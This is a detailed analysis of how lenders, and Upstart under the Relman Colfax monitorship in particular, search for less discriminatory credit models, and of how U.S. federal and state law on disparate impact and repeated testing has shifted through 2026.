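Both models raised the AIR for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 raised it to at least 0.90 for every group tested. The monitor did not report the same for Model 2, which suggests that Model 2 would have left Black applicants below 0.90. But Model 2 was well within the 10-point limit and just within the stricter 5-point limit, while Model 4 was outside both.

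The profit figures are the strongest evidence against Model 2. Upstart would have gained, because it earns a fee on each accepted loan, but its partners would have earned less on the loans they funded. Upstart depends on those partners for capital, so their lower earnings could eventually hurt Upstart too.

However, the estimates probably overstate the losses. They are calculated as if the baseline's predictions were correct, so any disagreement with the baseline counts as a mistake by the alternative. When the monitor checked actual repayment on loans from 2017 and early 2018, it found that the baseline and both alternatives had predicted too many defaults. Some applicants the baseline rejected would presumably have repaid.

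The monitor also used the *F1 score* to test how well the models identified borrowers who later defaulted, leaving early repayment aside. The score combines the share of predicted defaults that were correct with the share of actual defaults that the model caught. Model 2 matched the baseline at every level of risk. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who defaulted but wrongly flagged fewer of those who repaid. So Model 2's extra error did not appear to come from lending to more people who could not repay.

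The out-of-time test described earlier also supported the monitor's 10-point limit. A different alternative had shown a loss of 8.9 points, close to the edge of the interval, and that loss almost disappeared on newer loans. This was a single comparison on one quarter of new loans, and the monitor interpreted it cautiously.

Relman Colfax concluded that it would likely have recommended Model 2. But it acknowledged in its last report that it never tested whether the model predicted risk much less accurately for some groups, which was one of its own conditions.

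### The model changes

Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, finished its analysis. In its third report, in September 2022, Relman Colfax therefore recommended a procedure rather than a specific alternative model. It recommended that Upstart measure disparities in its current model or its next update, search for alternatives if it found significant disparities, and adopt any alternative that met the conditions. It also recommended that Upstart do the same for later updates and report the results while the monitorship lasted.

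The change also weakened the monitor's position. Upstart had promised to adopt the monitor's "Recommendations", which the agreement defined as less discriminatory alternatives. It is doubtful whether that promise covered a standard for judging alternatives that no one had found yet.

The search took much longer than planned. The parties had expected a report every four months, but after the first report in April 2021, the others came at intervals of about seven, ten and eighteen months. The delay was partly due to an outsider doing the work. The monitor had to build a replica of the model and use cumbersome safeguards for confidential data, and Relman Colfax said this made the testing significantly slower than similar work inside a company. A lender searching on its own systems should be able to finish sooner.

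Upstart could have tried Model 2's variables and settings on the new version as a starting point for another search. That would have worked best if the new version used mostly the same inputs, because new variables might have brought back information that the search had removed. In any case, the monitor would have had to measure accuracy and disparity again.

The CFPB had a similar problem with the pace of change. It had given Upstart a *no-action letter* in 2017, promising not to take action over certain possible violations while the letter was in force, and it issued a new one the day before the monitorship agreement. The CFPB (2020) promised for 36 months not to bring discrimination cases under its credit rules over Upstart's use of the model. In return Upstart had to:

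- notify the agency of significant changes to the model before using them;
- test the model periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group;
- research methods that might produce less discriminatory alternatives;
- report periodically on how its customers and the model's performance were changing;
- compare its model's effect on access to credit with that of other models;
- give the agency access to the software code used for these checks.

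On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to review them, but Upstart wanted to respond quickly to market changes and asked to end its no-action letter early. The agency agreed in June. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the agency accepted that its review would have kept Upstart from making quick decisions about its model, and added that it had never done the analysis needed to say whether the model complied with the law. Upstart said it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of economic change, and promised to keep testing every update before using it.

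The timing suggests that this may have been the update that replaced the model before the monitor finished its search, but neither the CFPB nor Relman Colfax identified it as such. Either way, Upstart gave up its protection from enforcement to avoid waiting for a review, even though the letter had well over a year left.

### What Upstart adopted

By the end of the monitorship in March 2024, Upstart had adopted most of the recommendations. Relman Colfax reported that the company had improved the disparate impact testing it did before every model update and now searched for alternatives whenever any tested group had a statistically significant disparity and an AIR below 0.90. It did so even if the model predicted risk accurately for each group. Upstart also agreed to all the monitor's conditions for an acceptable alternative except the one on performance.

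Upstart had also developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing. Citing operating costs, it planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when the AIR fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use a more traditional search. If a model had a significant disparity and also overestimated a protected group's default risk relative to the comparison group's, however, Upstart would use adversarial debiasing to correct the overestimate. Relman Colfax thought that if the new method worked well, Upstart should use it whenever the AIR was below 0.90.

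The cost argument matters more for a company that updates often, because it pays for a search each time. But Upstart's own account of the older methods makes its 2024 plan harder to defend. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* reports that removing variables had reduced accuracy without making the company's models much fairer, and that tuning the models' settings had brought small gains and was too slow and costly for frequent use. Under the 2024 plan, Upstart would normally use these older methods to search for alternatives to a model with an AIR of 0.82.

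Relman Colfax did not validate the new method. It also did not recommend any particular alternative model during the monitorship, so its reports contain no example of Upstart using a model the monitor had found.

### The impasse over accuracy

Upstart rejected the Uncertainty Interval and instead compares two models directly. It trains both on the same data, tests them on the same folds, and calculates the difference in error on each fold. It then tests whether the average difference could be due to chance.

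The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results. The errors below are invented because Upstart's real scores are confidential, but they match the monitor's standard error of 10 points and Model 2's average loss of 4.8.

| Fold held out | Baseline error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 504 | 4 |
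| 4 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| 5 | 530 | 534 | 4 |
| Average | 500 | 504.8 | 4.8 |
| Standard error | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

The alternative passes the monitor's test, because 504.8 is within 10 points of 500, but it fails Upstart's test. Some folds are harder to predict than others, but they are harder for both models, so the difference between the models varies very little from fold to fold. That difference is nearly ten times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real.

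Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate on this kind of data. The monitor objected that a real difference in accuracy can still be too small to matter, especially once economic conditions or applicants change. In an interview for American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, Stephen Hayes, who led the Relman Colfax team, said that lenders were probably fooling themselves if they thought half a percentage point on a development metric would decide whether they made a profit.

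Upstart already accepts this kind of reasoning about disparities. It searches for alternatives only when a gap is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It also applies a size test to its own updates, since it typically wants a new model to improve the error score by at least one point before it switches. By that standard, Upstart would struggle to justify rejecting an alternative that was half a point worse. Model 2's loss of 4.8 points was large enough that the company would normally have updated its model to avoid it.

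One weakness of the Uncertainty Interval is that it measures how precisely the lender knows the baseline's error, not how much extra error the lender can afford. All else equal, a lender with four times as many loans as another would have an interval half as wide. It would have to reject alternatives that the smaller lender could accept, even if each point of error cost both lenders the same amount per loan. Repeated searches raise another problem, because if each adopted alternative became the next baseline, a lender could add several points of error in every round without ever breaking the rule.

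The cost of the error, in profit or defaults, would be a more direct test of business need. Relman Colfax estimated profits but treated them as secondary, because the estimates depended on the assumption that the baseline was right. Better estimates would require repayment data on people the baseline rejects, which Upstart didn't have.

Upstart also argued that it could not tolerate the losses in accuracy that some banks accept, because the lenders and investors who buy its predictions care a great deal about accuracy. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told American Banker that bank regulators had not signaled that they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. Relman Colfax agreed that the right tolerance depends on the business, and conceded that a court might side with Upstart and require an alternative to match the baseline's measured accuracy.

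But developers train a baseline model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so an alternative that also aims to reduce disparity will often score slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on equal accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt one, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

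The parties also discussed a program to offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified partly by neighborhood. Credit law allows such programs under certain conditions. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design it but took no position on its merits. The monitorship ended with the dispute unresolved. In the joint announcement from Upstart (2024), Hoopes said the company's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, while the Legal Defense Fund called for more guidance from regulators.

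### Upstart's testing since 2024

Upstart has since explained how its version of adversarial debiasing works. It first trains the main model for accuracy alone and holds its predictions fixed. It then trains a separate adjuster, which changes the predictions enough to hide applicants' demographic traits from the adversary while keeping them close to the originals. Upstart describes this as faster to run and easier to extend to new products than the standard method. The monitor's search failed because Upstart replaced its model before the search was finished, and the new method could help with that problem because the company can add an adjustment to each new version without redesigning the main model. Upstart has not published the accuracy losses or AIRs that outsiders would need to compare the method with Model 2.

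Upstart's *The State of Fair-Lending Testing* reports that the company shares test results with more than 100 lending partners. It asks regulators to set a disparity threshold that would trigger further testing, and suggests an AIR of 0.8. That threshold would require fewer searches than the 0.90 that Upstart adopted during the monitorship. The paper also asks regulators to define how much accuracy a lender should give up for a more inclusive model.

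Upstart publishes annual comparisons of its model with a simple credit model that has seven inputs. According to its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart's model would approve 41% more applicants overall than the simple model and 52% more Black applicants. These figures imply that the approval rate for Black applicants, relative to the rate for everyone, was about 8% higher under Upstart's model than under the simple one. The figures are not enough to determine whether the AIR was above 0.90, or whether another version of Upstart's model would have had a smaller gap.

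The comparison also applies a model version launched in December 2025 to everyone who applied that year. Upstart updates its model throughout the year, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so most of those applicants received decisions from earlier versions. The published figures do not measure how those versions treated them.

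## Does the law require the search to be repeated?

Upstart kept searching because it had accepted the monitor's recommendation to do so. Most firms have accepted no such recommendation, so their obligations depend on the general law. No federal statute requires a firm to search for less discriminatory alternatives, or to search again when its model or data change. Some federal agency documents have come close to requiring this, but the government has dropped or attacked them since 2025. New York's insurance regulator has made the clearest call for repeated searches.

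### Liability without a duty to search

A firm can lose a disparate impact case if a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need as the model it used. Liability depends on whether such an alternative exists, so a firm that searched carefully may still lose if it missed one, and a firm that never searched may win if there was none to find. Under a duty to search, fault would instead depend on whether the firm had searched carefully. A duty to repeat the search would also need a trigger, such as a new version of the model or the end of a year.

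Suppose a lender finishes a search in January and adopts a model with an AIR of 0.92. It retrains the model in July, and the new version has an AIR of 0.84. In August the lender uses the new version to reject an applicant, who sues. The January search covered alternatives to a model the lender no longer uses, so it is weak evidence that the July version had no less discriminatory alternative. But the lender broke no federal rule by skipping a search in July. It would lose only if it could not justify the July version, or if the applicant proved that an alternative existed. The risk of losing such a suit still gives the lender a reason to search again when it retrains.

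The threat is weaker for employers. Under Title VII, a plaintiff who relies on an alternative must show that the employer "refuses to adopt" it. An employer that never searched for a better model, and was never offered one, can argue that it has not refused anything. The statute does not settle when a refusal occurs, though, and a court might find one when the employer rejects an alternative that the plaintiff presents during the case.

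### The 1978 employee selection guidelines

The closest thing to a national duty to search again is in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department, adopted in 1978. The guidelines are now in the Code of Federal Regulations and cover tests and any other procedure that an employer uses to make employment decisions. According to an article in the National Law Review, that definition is broad enough to include AI screening tools.

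An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact normally has to justify it with a *validity study*, which gathers evidence that the procedure measures or predicts job performance. As part of that study, the employer should investigate alternatives with as little adverse impact as possible. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", it should use the one with the smaller impact. The investigation should also cover other ways of using the same procedure, such as using a test to screen out people below a passing score instead of ranking everyone by their results.

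An employer that has made a reasonable effort to learn about alternatives, and has shown validity, may keep using its procedure until "it should reasonably be reviewed for currency". The guidelines set no date for this review. They say there are "no absolutes" and direct employers to consider all the circumstances, including changes in the job and the labor market. A retailer that validated a test for cashiers in 2020 might rely on it for years. If the cashiers later began packing online orders, the retailer would probably need a new study, which should include a new investigation of alternatives.

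An employer should also investigate an alternative presented by an outsider if there is evidence that it has a smaller adverse impact and strong evidence that it is valid for the same job in a similar setting. This obligation covers only that alternative, so the employer does not have to start a full search.

These provisions are harder to apply to a model that an employer retrains every month. If each version counts as a new procedure, the employer might need new evidence of validity and a new search for alternatives each time. If retraining only updates one continuing procedure, a single study might be enough until the job or the labor market changes. The guidelines mention those changes but not changes in the procedure itself, probably because a paper test stays the same until someone rewrites it. An employer would still struggle to use a study of the previous version to justify one that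 selects noticeably different people.

The guidelines are also limited because they state what an employer "should" do about alternatives and require no validity study where a procedure has no adverse impact. An employer whose selection rates are close to equal therefore has no reason under the guidelines to search, however often it retrains its model.

The guidelines remain in force but may not last. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that they are unconstitutional. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from federal hiring rules. That change took effect on July 31 and has little practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC's plans for the coming year include a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's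 *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October, the EEOC had sent the proposal to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would remove the only federal text that links a search for alternatives to the age of the evidence, but it would not change Title VII.

### What the CFPB told lenders in 2023

Credit rules never had an equivalent of the 1978 guidelines. The nearest thing was a 2023 speech by Patrice Ficklin, who led the CFPB's fair lending office, at a conference of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for fair access to credit. NCRC's *CFPB Puts Lenders & FinTechs On Notice* quotes her as saying that "testing and updating models regularly to reflect less discriminatory alternatives is critical". She also wanted lenders to test how they implemented a model, including its cutoffs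 and other rules applied to its output. A lender that followed her advice would have caught a change in AIR that came from a new cutoff, even if it had not retrained the model.

NCRC's general counsel, Brad Blower, interpreted the speech as announcing what he called an "affirmative duty to monitor, refine and update lending models". NCRC had been asking regulators for such a requirement since 2020. The remarks NCRC quotes describe what a lender needs to do to manage its legal risk, but they do not identify a law that a lender would break by failing to search again.

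The CFPB's written rules at the time supported less than Blower claimed. The official commentary on less discriminatory means set a standard of liability, but it did not order lenders to search or set a schedule for testing. Still, the CFPB examined many lenders, and those that expected an examination had good reason to take the advice seriously.

### The case for a duty to search

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for requiring the search. It calls for firms in housing, employment and credit to search for and adopt less discriminatory models before using a system with disparate effects.

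Black and colleagues start from model multiplicity. If a less discriminatory model almost always exists, a court learns little from proof that one exists, and it would be more useful to ask what reasonable steps the firm took to find it. They add that it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" when reasonable effort would turn up an equally accurate model with less disparate effect. They also think the search need not take much extra work, because developers already train many models to find the most accurate one and would only have to compare disparities as well.

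They find some support in early cases. The 1971 *Lorillard* decision made the absence of acceptable alternatives part of the employer's defense, and three more federal appeals courts had followed it by 1974. In 1975 the Supreme Court described alternatives as something for the plaintiff to prove, but it said so in passing, having already found the employer's tests unlawful for another reason. This history weakens the claim that plaintiffs have always carried the burden. It does not create a duty to search, because a court applying *Lorillard* would still ask whether an acceptable alternative existed.

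The proposed duty applies before a firm deploys a model. That would cover a retrained version, which the firm also has to deploy, and the cost argument is especially strong there because retraining produces new candidates anyway. The duty fits less well when the applicants change but the model doesn't. In the earlier example of a local employer closing, the AIR fell from 0.93 to 0.83 without a new deployment. Ficklin's call for regular testing would cover that case.

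Repeating the search also makes the proposal more demanding. If a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists, a firm that searches before every update may find one almost every time. A duty to adopt those alternatives would then push the firm to keep reducing the gap with each update. Black and colleagues accept that a search can cost more than a developer is willing or able to bear. A standard of reasonable effort would limit the work in each round but would not by itself determine how many rounds the law could require.

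### The Justice Department's objection

The strongest official opposition comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which advises the executive branch on the law and is part of the Justice Department, wrote the opinion at the EEOC's request. The office argues that disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that are probably intentional discrimination. Otherwise, it says, the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race.

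Under the office's standard, the plaintiff alone would have to find an alternative and prove that it had less disparate impact and was equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. In the dispute over Upstart's accuracy, the monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 despite its small losses in accuracy and estimated profit, but an employer with similar evidence could reject an alternative fairly easily under the office's standard.

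The legal support for "equally effective" is weaker than the opinion suggests. The office inserts those words in brackets when it quotes Title VII, because the statute does not contain them. It cites in support *Wards Cove*, the 1989 Supreme Court ruling that Congress bypassed when it restored the earlier law on alternatives, and a passage from a 1988 opinion that did not have a majority. It also cites a 2015 housing case, in which the Court asked for an alternative that "serves the entity's legitimate needs". That wording could allow a small loss of accuracy. Black and colleagues likewise conclude that existing authority does not require exact equality and may allow some added cost.

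The office's constitutional objection would apply to voluntary searches too. The office argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer that drops a variable because that narrows a racial gap could face that accusation. The office also complains that employers often cannot know whether their practices have an adverse impact until they study it, and that this brings race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. Measuring the gap after every update would bring race into the evaluation each time.

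Much of this argument relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Court ruled against the city, which lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. But those candidates had already taken the exam and come to rely on it. The Court also said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A search that ends before a new version scores anyone looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, so it is safer than changing a model after seeing who passed. However, the Court has not applied *Ricci* to such a search.

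Black and colleagues' claim that nearly every model has a better alternative also makes it easier for the Justice Department to argue that a duty to adopt one would put constant pressure on employers to consider race. A duty limited to large gaps and to alternatives with only minor drawbacks would be less vulnerable to that argument.

The DOJ opinion cannot settle the question for courts. It neither changes Title VII nor ends private disparate impact claims, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. State-law claims also survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

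### The federal retreat on credit

The Justice Department's opinion was part of a wider change of policy. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that the order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include such liability. Those laws remain in force, because a president can direct agencies' enforcement priorities by executive order but cannot repeal a statute that way.

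The CFPB acted on the order by publishing a rule on April 22, 2026, that took effect on July 21. For almost fifty years, federal credit rules had recognized disparate impact, which they called the "effects test". The new rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an effects test.

The CFPB's main argument in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) is based on the wording of the Act. In the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB found no reference to consequences there or in any closely connected provision. It noted that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original rule, had relied entirely on what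 congressional committees said while Congress was considering the Act.

The CFPB also worried that lenders would try to avoid liability by considering race when designing their policies, and that they would hesitate to adopt cheaper or more innovative methods because they could not predict the effect on each group. It added that its reading avoided constitutional doubts, but it did not decide whether disparate impact liability was unconstitutional.

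Opponents have a good answer on congressional intent. In 1976 a Senate committee report named two Supreme Court employment cases, *Griggs* and *Albemarle*, as guides to applying the Act, "especially with respect to the allocations of burdens of proof". *Albemarle* described alternatives as a separate step, so the committee apparently expected that step to apply to credit. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* adds that Congress amended the Act several times without curtailing disparate impact claims. The Center is not neutral, since its lawyers are challenging the rule in court.

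The CFPB has the better argument if courts look only at the text, because the relevant part of Title VII refers to practices that "adversely affect" a worker, and the credit statute has no such phrase. The committee report is unusually direct evidence against the CFPB's reading. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Since 2024 it has required courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so the new rule binds them no more than the old one did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

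The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. A few commenters asked whether lenders could still lawfully use proxy analysis to check their compliance. The search for less discriminatory alternatives usually depends on this analysis because most lenders have to estimate applicants' race.

The new official commentary may also create a problem for lenders that search. It treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with "the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. A lender that adds an input because it favors one group would be easier to accuse than one that removes an input to narrow a gap, because removing an input does not obviously create a proxy for race.

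Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first, *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, in the federal court for the District of Columbia in May 2026. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB mishandled its analysis of costs and its response to comments, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

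The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the later suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. The Legal Defense Fund and NCLC represent them, Rouzer reports. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing. If the plaintiffs win, the old effects test could return. That would restore liability for using the wrong model, but it would not create a duty to search on any schedule.

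### Which claims remain

The retreat leaves Congress's laws in place, and people can still sue under them. A firm's legal exposure depends on what it uses its model to decide.

| Decision | Main federal law | Can an applicant still claim disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and home equity loans | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Renting a home | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Hiring and promotion | Title VII | Yes |
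| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

The Fair Housing Act claims rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. HUD's proposal to repeal its disparate impact regulations would not overturn that decision but could leave courts with less guidance on how to apply it. Upstart's personal loans belong in the last row, where the federal claim is now most doubtful.

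A lender that makes such loans may still face claims under state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded creditors that a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. A lender that uses one model nationwide would therefore take a risk if it stopped searching because of the CFPB's rule, since it could still have to defend that model in a state court.

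### State rules on testing and updates

Several states have gone beyond general discrimination law to address automated systems directly. Most of their rules call for testing or monitoring, which would reveal a disparity between groups but not necessarily a less discriminatory alternative.

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state introduced governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. These rules require insurers to document their testing and monitor their models, including for drift. Under the 2021 law, a worse outcome for a protected group is unfair if it goes beyond what the group's insurance losses and costs reasonably explain. That test compares the outcome with the insurer's costs, so an insurer can apply it without looking for another model.

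The broader AI act that Colorado passed in 2024 would have required a firm using a high-risk system, such as one for lending or hiring, to assess the system's impact every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it, but the act did not require a search for less discriminatory alternatives. It also exempted some changes that a system made by continuing to learn after deployment, provided the firm had planned for and documented them in its first assessment, so some routine retraining might not have triggered a new assessment. The legislature later postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a firm's present duties.

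The disparate impact rules that New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted in December 2025 cover automated tools as well as older practices. Much as under federal law, whether a practice is lawful can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative is available. This gives firms a reason to search for alternatives, but the rules set no timetable for the search.

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, do not require employers to test or search, but they give employers a more specific reason to repeat their tests. If someone sues over an automated system, the court can consider any testing the employer did to avoid discrimination, including its "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" and how the employer responded to the results. Because recency counts, testing a version replaced two years ago would help the employer less than testing the current one. A search for alternatives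 could also count in the employer's favor as a response to a bad result.

Massachusetts has acted through a settlement instead of a rule. In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million after the state's attorney general accused it of failing to test its lending model for disparate impact. The model's inputs included the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. According to the attorney general, the settlement requires Earnest to set up fair lending testing, internal controls and risk assessments for its models. Those terms bind only Earnest, but they show other lenders in the state what the attorney general expects. They are stronger evidence of a duty to test models for disparate impact than of a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

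New York's insurance regulator asked for more in a July 2024 circular letter on AI and outside consumer data. An insurer should first check whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should determine whether the effect has a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it has one, the insurer should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs, and document the search. The insurer should test before it puts a system into use, regularly afterwards, and whenever it makes a material change to the system or its data.

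Under the circular, insurers test routinely and search again only if a test finds a disproportionate effect that they can explain. An insurer that retrained its model and found no such effect would not need a new search. The regulator also lets insurers decide which changes are material and what "regularly" means. A circular letter gives the regulator's interpretation of existing insurance law, so it carries less weight in court than a statute, but insurers need that regulator's permission to operate.

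## When is the search run again, and what is done each time?

Few firms are subject to a rule on when to search again, so most have to set their own. They can search after a deliberate change, such as retraining the model, or at regular intervals. Regular searches catch changes that build up without anyone deciding on them, such as drift in who applies.

### Events and dates that start a round

Four events matter most, and they call for different amounts of work.

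| Event | What it can change | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The lender retrains the model | Whom the model approves | Measure the new version, then search |
| It adds a data source | Which models it can build | Search in full, even if the AIR is steady |
| It moves the cutoff | The AIR, and which candidate is best | Recalculate both from saved scores |
| It enters a new market | Who applies | Measure the AIR among the new applicants |

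Repeating the search takes the least work when the cutoff has moved. If the lender kept every candidate model's scores for the test applicants, it can calculate each candidate's AIR at the new cutoff without training any models. A new market takes the longest because the lender has to wait until enough people there have applied.

Retraining is the hardest trigger to apply, because some firms retrain every month. If a full round trains 2,000 candidates, monthly rounds would train 24,000 models a year. A lender could instead run a full round once a year and a light round in the other months, retraining only the 20 or so designs that did best last time. That comes to about 2,200 models a year. The annual round is still necessary because the light rounds would miss any design that had become competitive since the last full search.

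If only "material" changes trigger a search, a team can avoid it by splitting one large change into several small ones, none of which counts. A fixed date also prevents this. But disparities can change between scheduled searches, so a lender that relied on the calendar alone could use a bad model for eleven months.

### What to measure between rounds

Monitoring has to cover the lender's final decisions as well as the model's scores. Asurity's *Credit Algorithms, Disparate Impact, and The Search For Less Discriminatory Alternatives* quotes Ficklin's 2023 advice to test "cutoffs and thresholds, and other overlays". An overlay is a rule the lender applies on top of the score. Suppose a model approves 46% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, for an AIR of 0.92. A minimum-income rule then removes 25% of the approved Black applicants and 15% of the approved white applicants. The final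 approval rates are 34.5% and 42.5%, for an AIR of 0.81, but a lender that monitored only the model would still report 0.92.

Evidence on accuracy arrives more slowly, because the lender knows its approvals the same day but learns about defaults only as loans mature. A monitoring program can therefore detect a fall in the AIR months before it can detect a fall in accuracy. In the meantime, the lender can watch for changes in its applicants, such as their incomes or the amounts they ask for.

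It also helps the lender to keep scoring new applicants with the best model it rejected last time, without using those scores for decisions. If that model's advantage in AIR grows, or its disadvantage in accuracy shrinks as loans mature, the lender has a specific reason to reconsider it.

Any alarm will sometimes go off by chance. Suppose a lender receives 5,000 applications a quarter from each group, and its true AIR stays at 0.92. Its measured AIR will still fall below the 0.90 threshold in about 15% of quarters, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is nearly 50%. If the true AIR is 0.88, the measured AIR will be above 0.90 about as often, and the lender will miss the problem that quarter. A false alarm is the less serious mistake, since at worst the lender runs a search it didn't need.

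### How lenders carry out a round

Much of what outsiders know about ordinary rounds comes from one set of interviews, reported in *The Fair Lending Model*. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) approached more than 100 people through their own contacts and referrals, and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organizations for up to an hour each. Nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator took part, and some participants may have made their work sound more careful than it was. The interviews took place before the CFPB dropped disparate impact from its rules. The interviews are good evidence of which practices exist but weaker evidence of how common they are.

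Before testing a model, many lenders rate its fair lending risk. The more directly a model affects decisions about consumers, the higher its risk rating and the deeper the testing. Models that approve or price loans get a full disparate impact analysis. Lenders also need to repeat the rating, because they might later start using a marketing score to set prices.

The lender starts the round by freezing a baseline, which consists of one version of the model, the cutoff, the overlays, a dated copy of the data and the method for estimating race. If any of these changed partway through, the lender could not tell whether a shift in the AIR came from a candidate or from that change. The live model can still change during the round, but the result may then come too late to use, as it did at Upstart.

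The lender should also fix its rules at this point, including the performance tolerance, the groups it will test and when it will stop. Hays and colleagues offer a statistical method for deciding when to stop. If the lender sets the tolerance after the search, it can choose the result it wants. For example, if the best candidate loses 1.8% in accuracy, the lender can reject it by setting the limit at 1.5% or accept it by setting the limit at 2%.

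Next the lender checks the inputs for variables that stand in for race or another protected characteristic. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often sort variables into a red list of those that are forbidden, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those clearly related to credit. A variable on last year's green list may need to be checked again, because its correlation with race can change as the lender enters new markets.

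The lender then measures the baseline's disparities. Several interviewees said they would search for an alternative if the model failed their firm's own test for disparate impact, but these tests differ a great deal. One lawyer's institution compares the model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's historical rates, and treats the model as low risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. That test can catch a model that exaggerates existing gaps, but a model can keep passing it while a less discriminatory alternative exists. Another lawyer's bank often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because the bank wasn't sure what testing would change. A lender that skips this testing would not notice if retraining lowered its AIR.

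Most participants searched mainly by dropping one variable at a time. The former regulator said that dropping or changing variables "tends to be as far as companies go". A few participants described firms that train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one within 1–2% of the baseline's performance. One engineer's firm sets a limit on the number of models and uses each one's results by group to decide what to try next. Another engineer had used adversarial debiasing and found it far more effective than dropping variables.

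RMA's *How To Identify Less Discriminatory Lending Alternatives and Why the Search Matters*, an article for bank risk managers, explains why the common method of dropping variables so often fails. If dropping a variable such as annual income narrows the gap a lot, it usually also makes the model much less accurate, and dropping one that barely affects accuracy usually barely changes the gap. Both of the article's writers work with Stratyfy, a company that serves lenders, and they recommend the kind of rule-based model its chief researcher studies. But several of the engineers interviewed also thought that dropping variables was no longer enough for complex models.

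When the search is repeated, the lender already knows which changes helped last time, so it can try those first and then look more widely. Samad and colleagues would compare types of model before tuning any of them, and the 2024 proposal by Black and colleagues adds choices such as how to fill in missing data.

The lender then discards candidates that fail its conditions on accuracy, stability and harm to other groups. Two engineers described a "train-crash" problem at this stage, in which a change that helps one demographic group often hurts another. One of them works with a two-by-seven grid of groups. Fewer candidates pass when a lender tests more groups.

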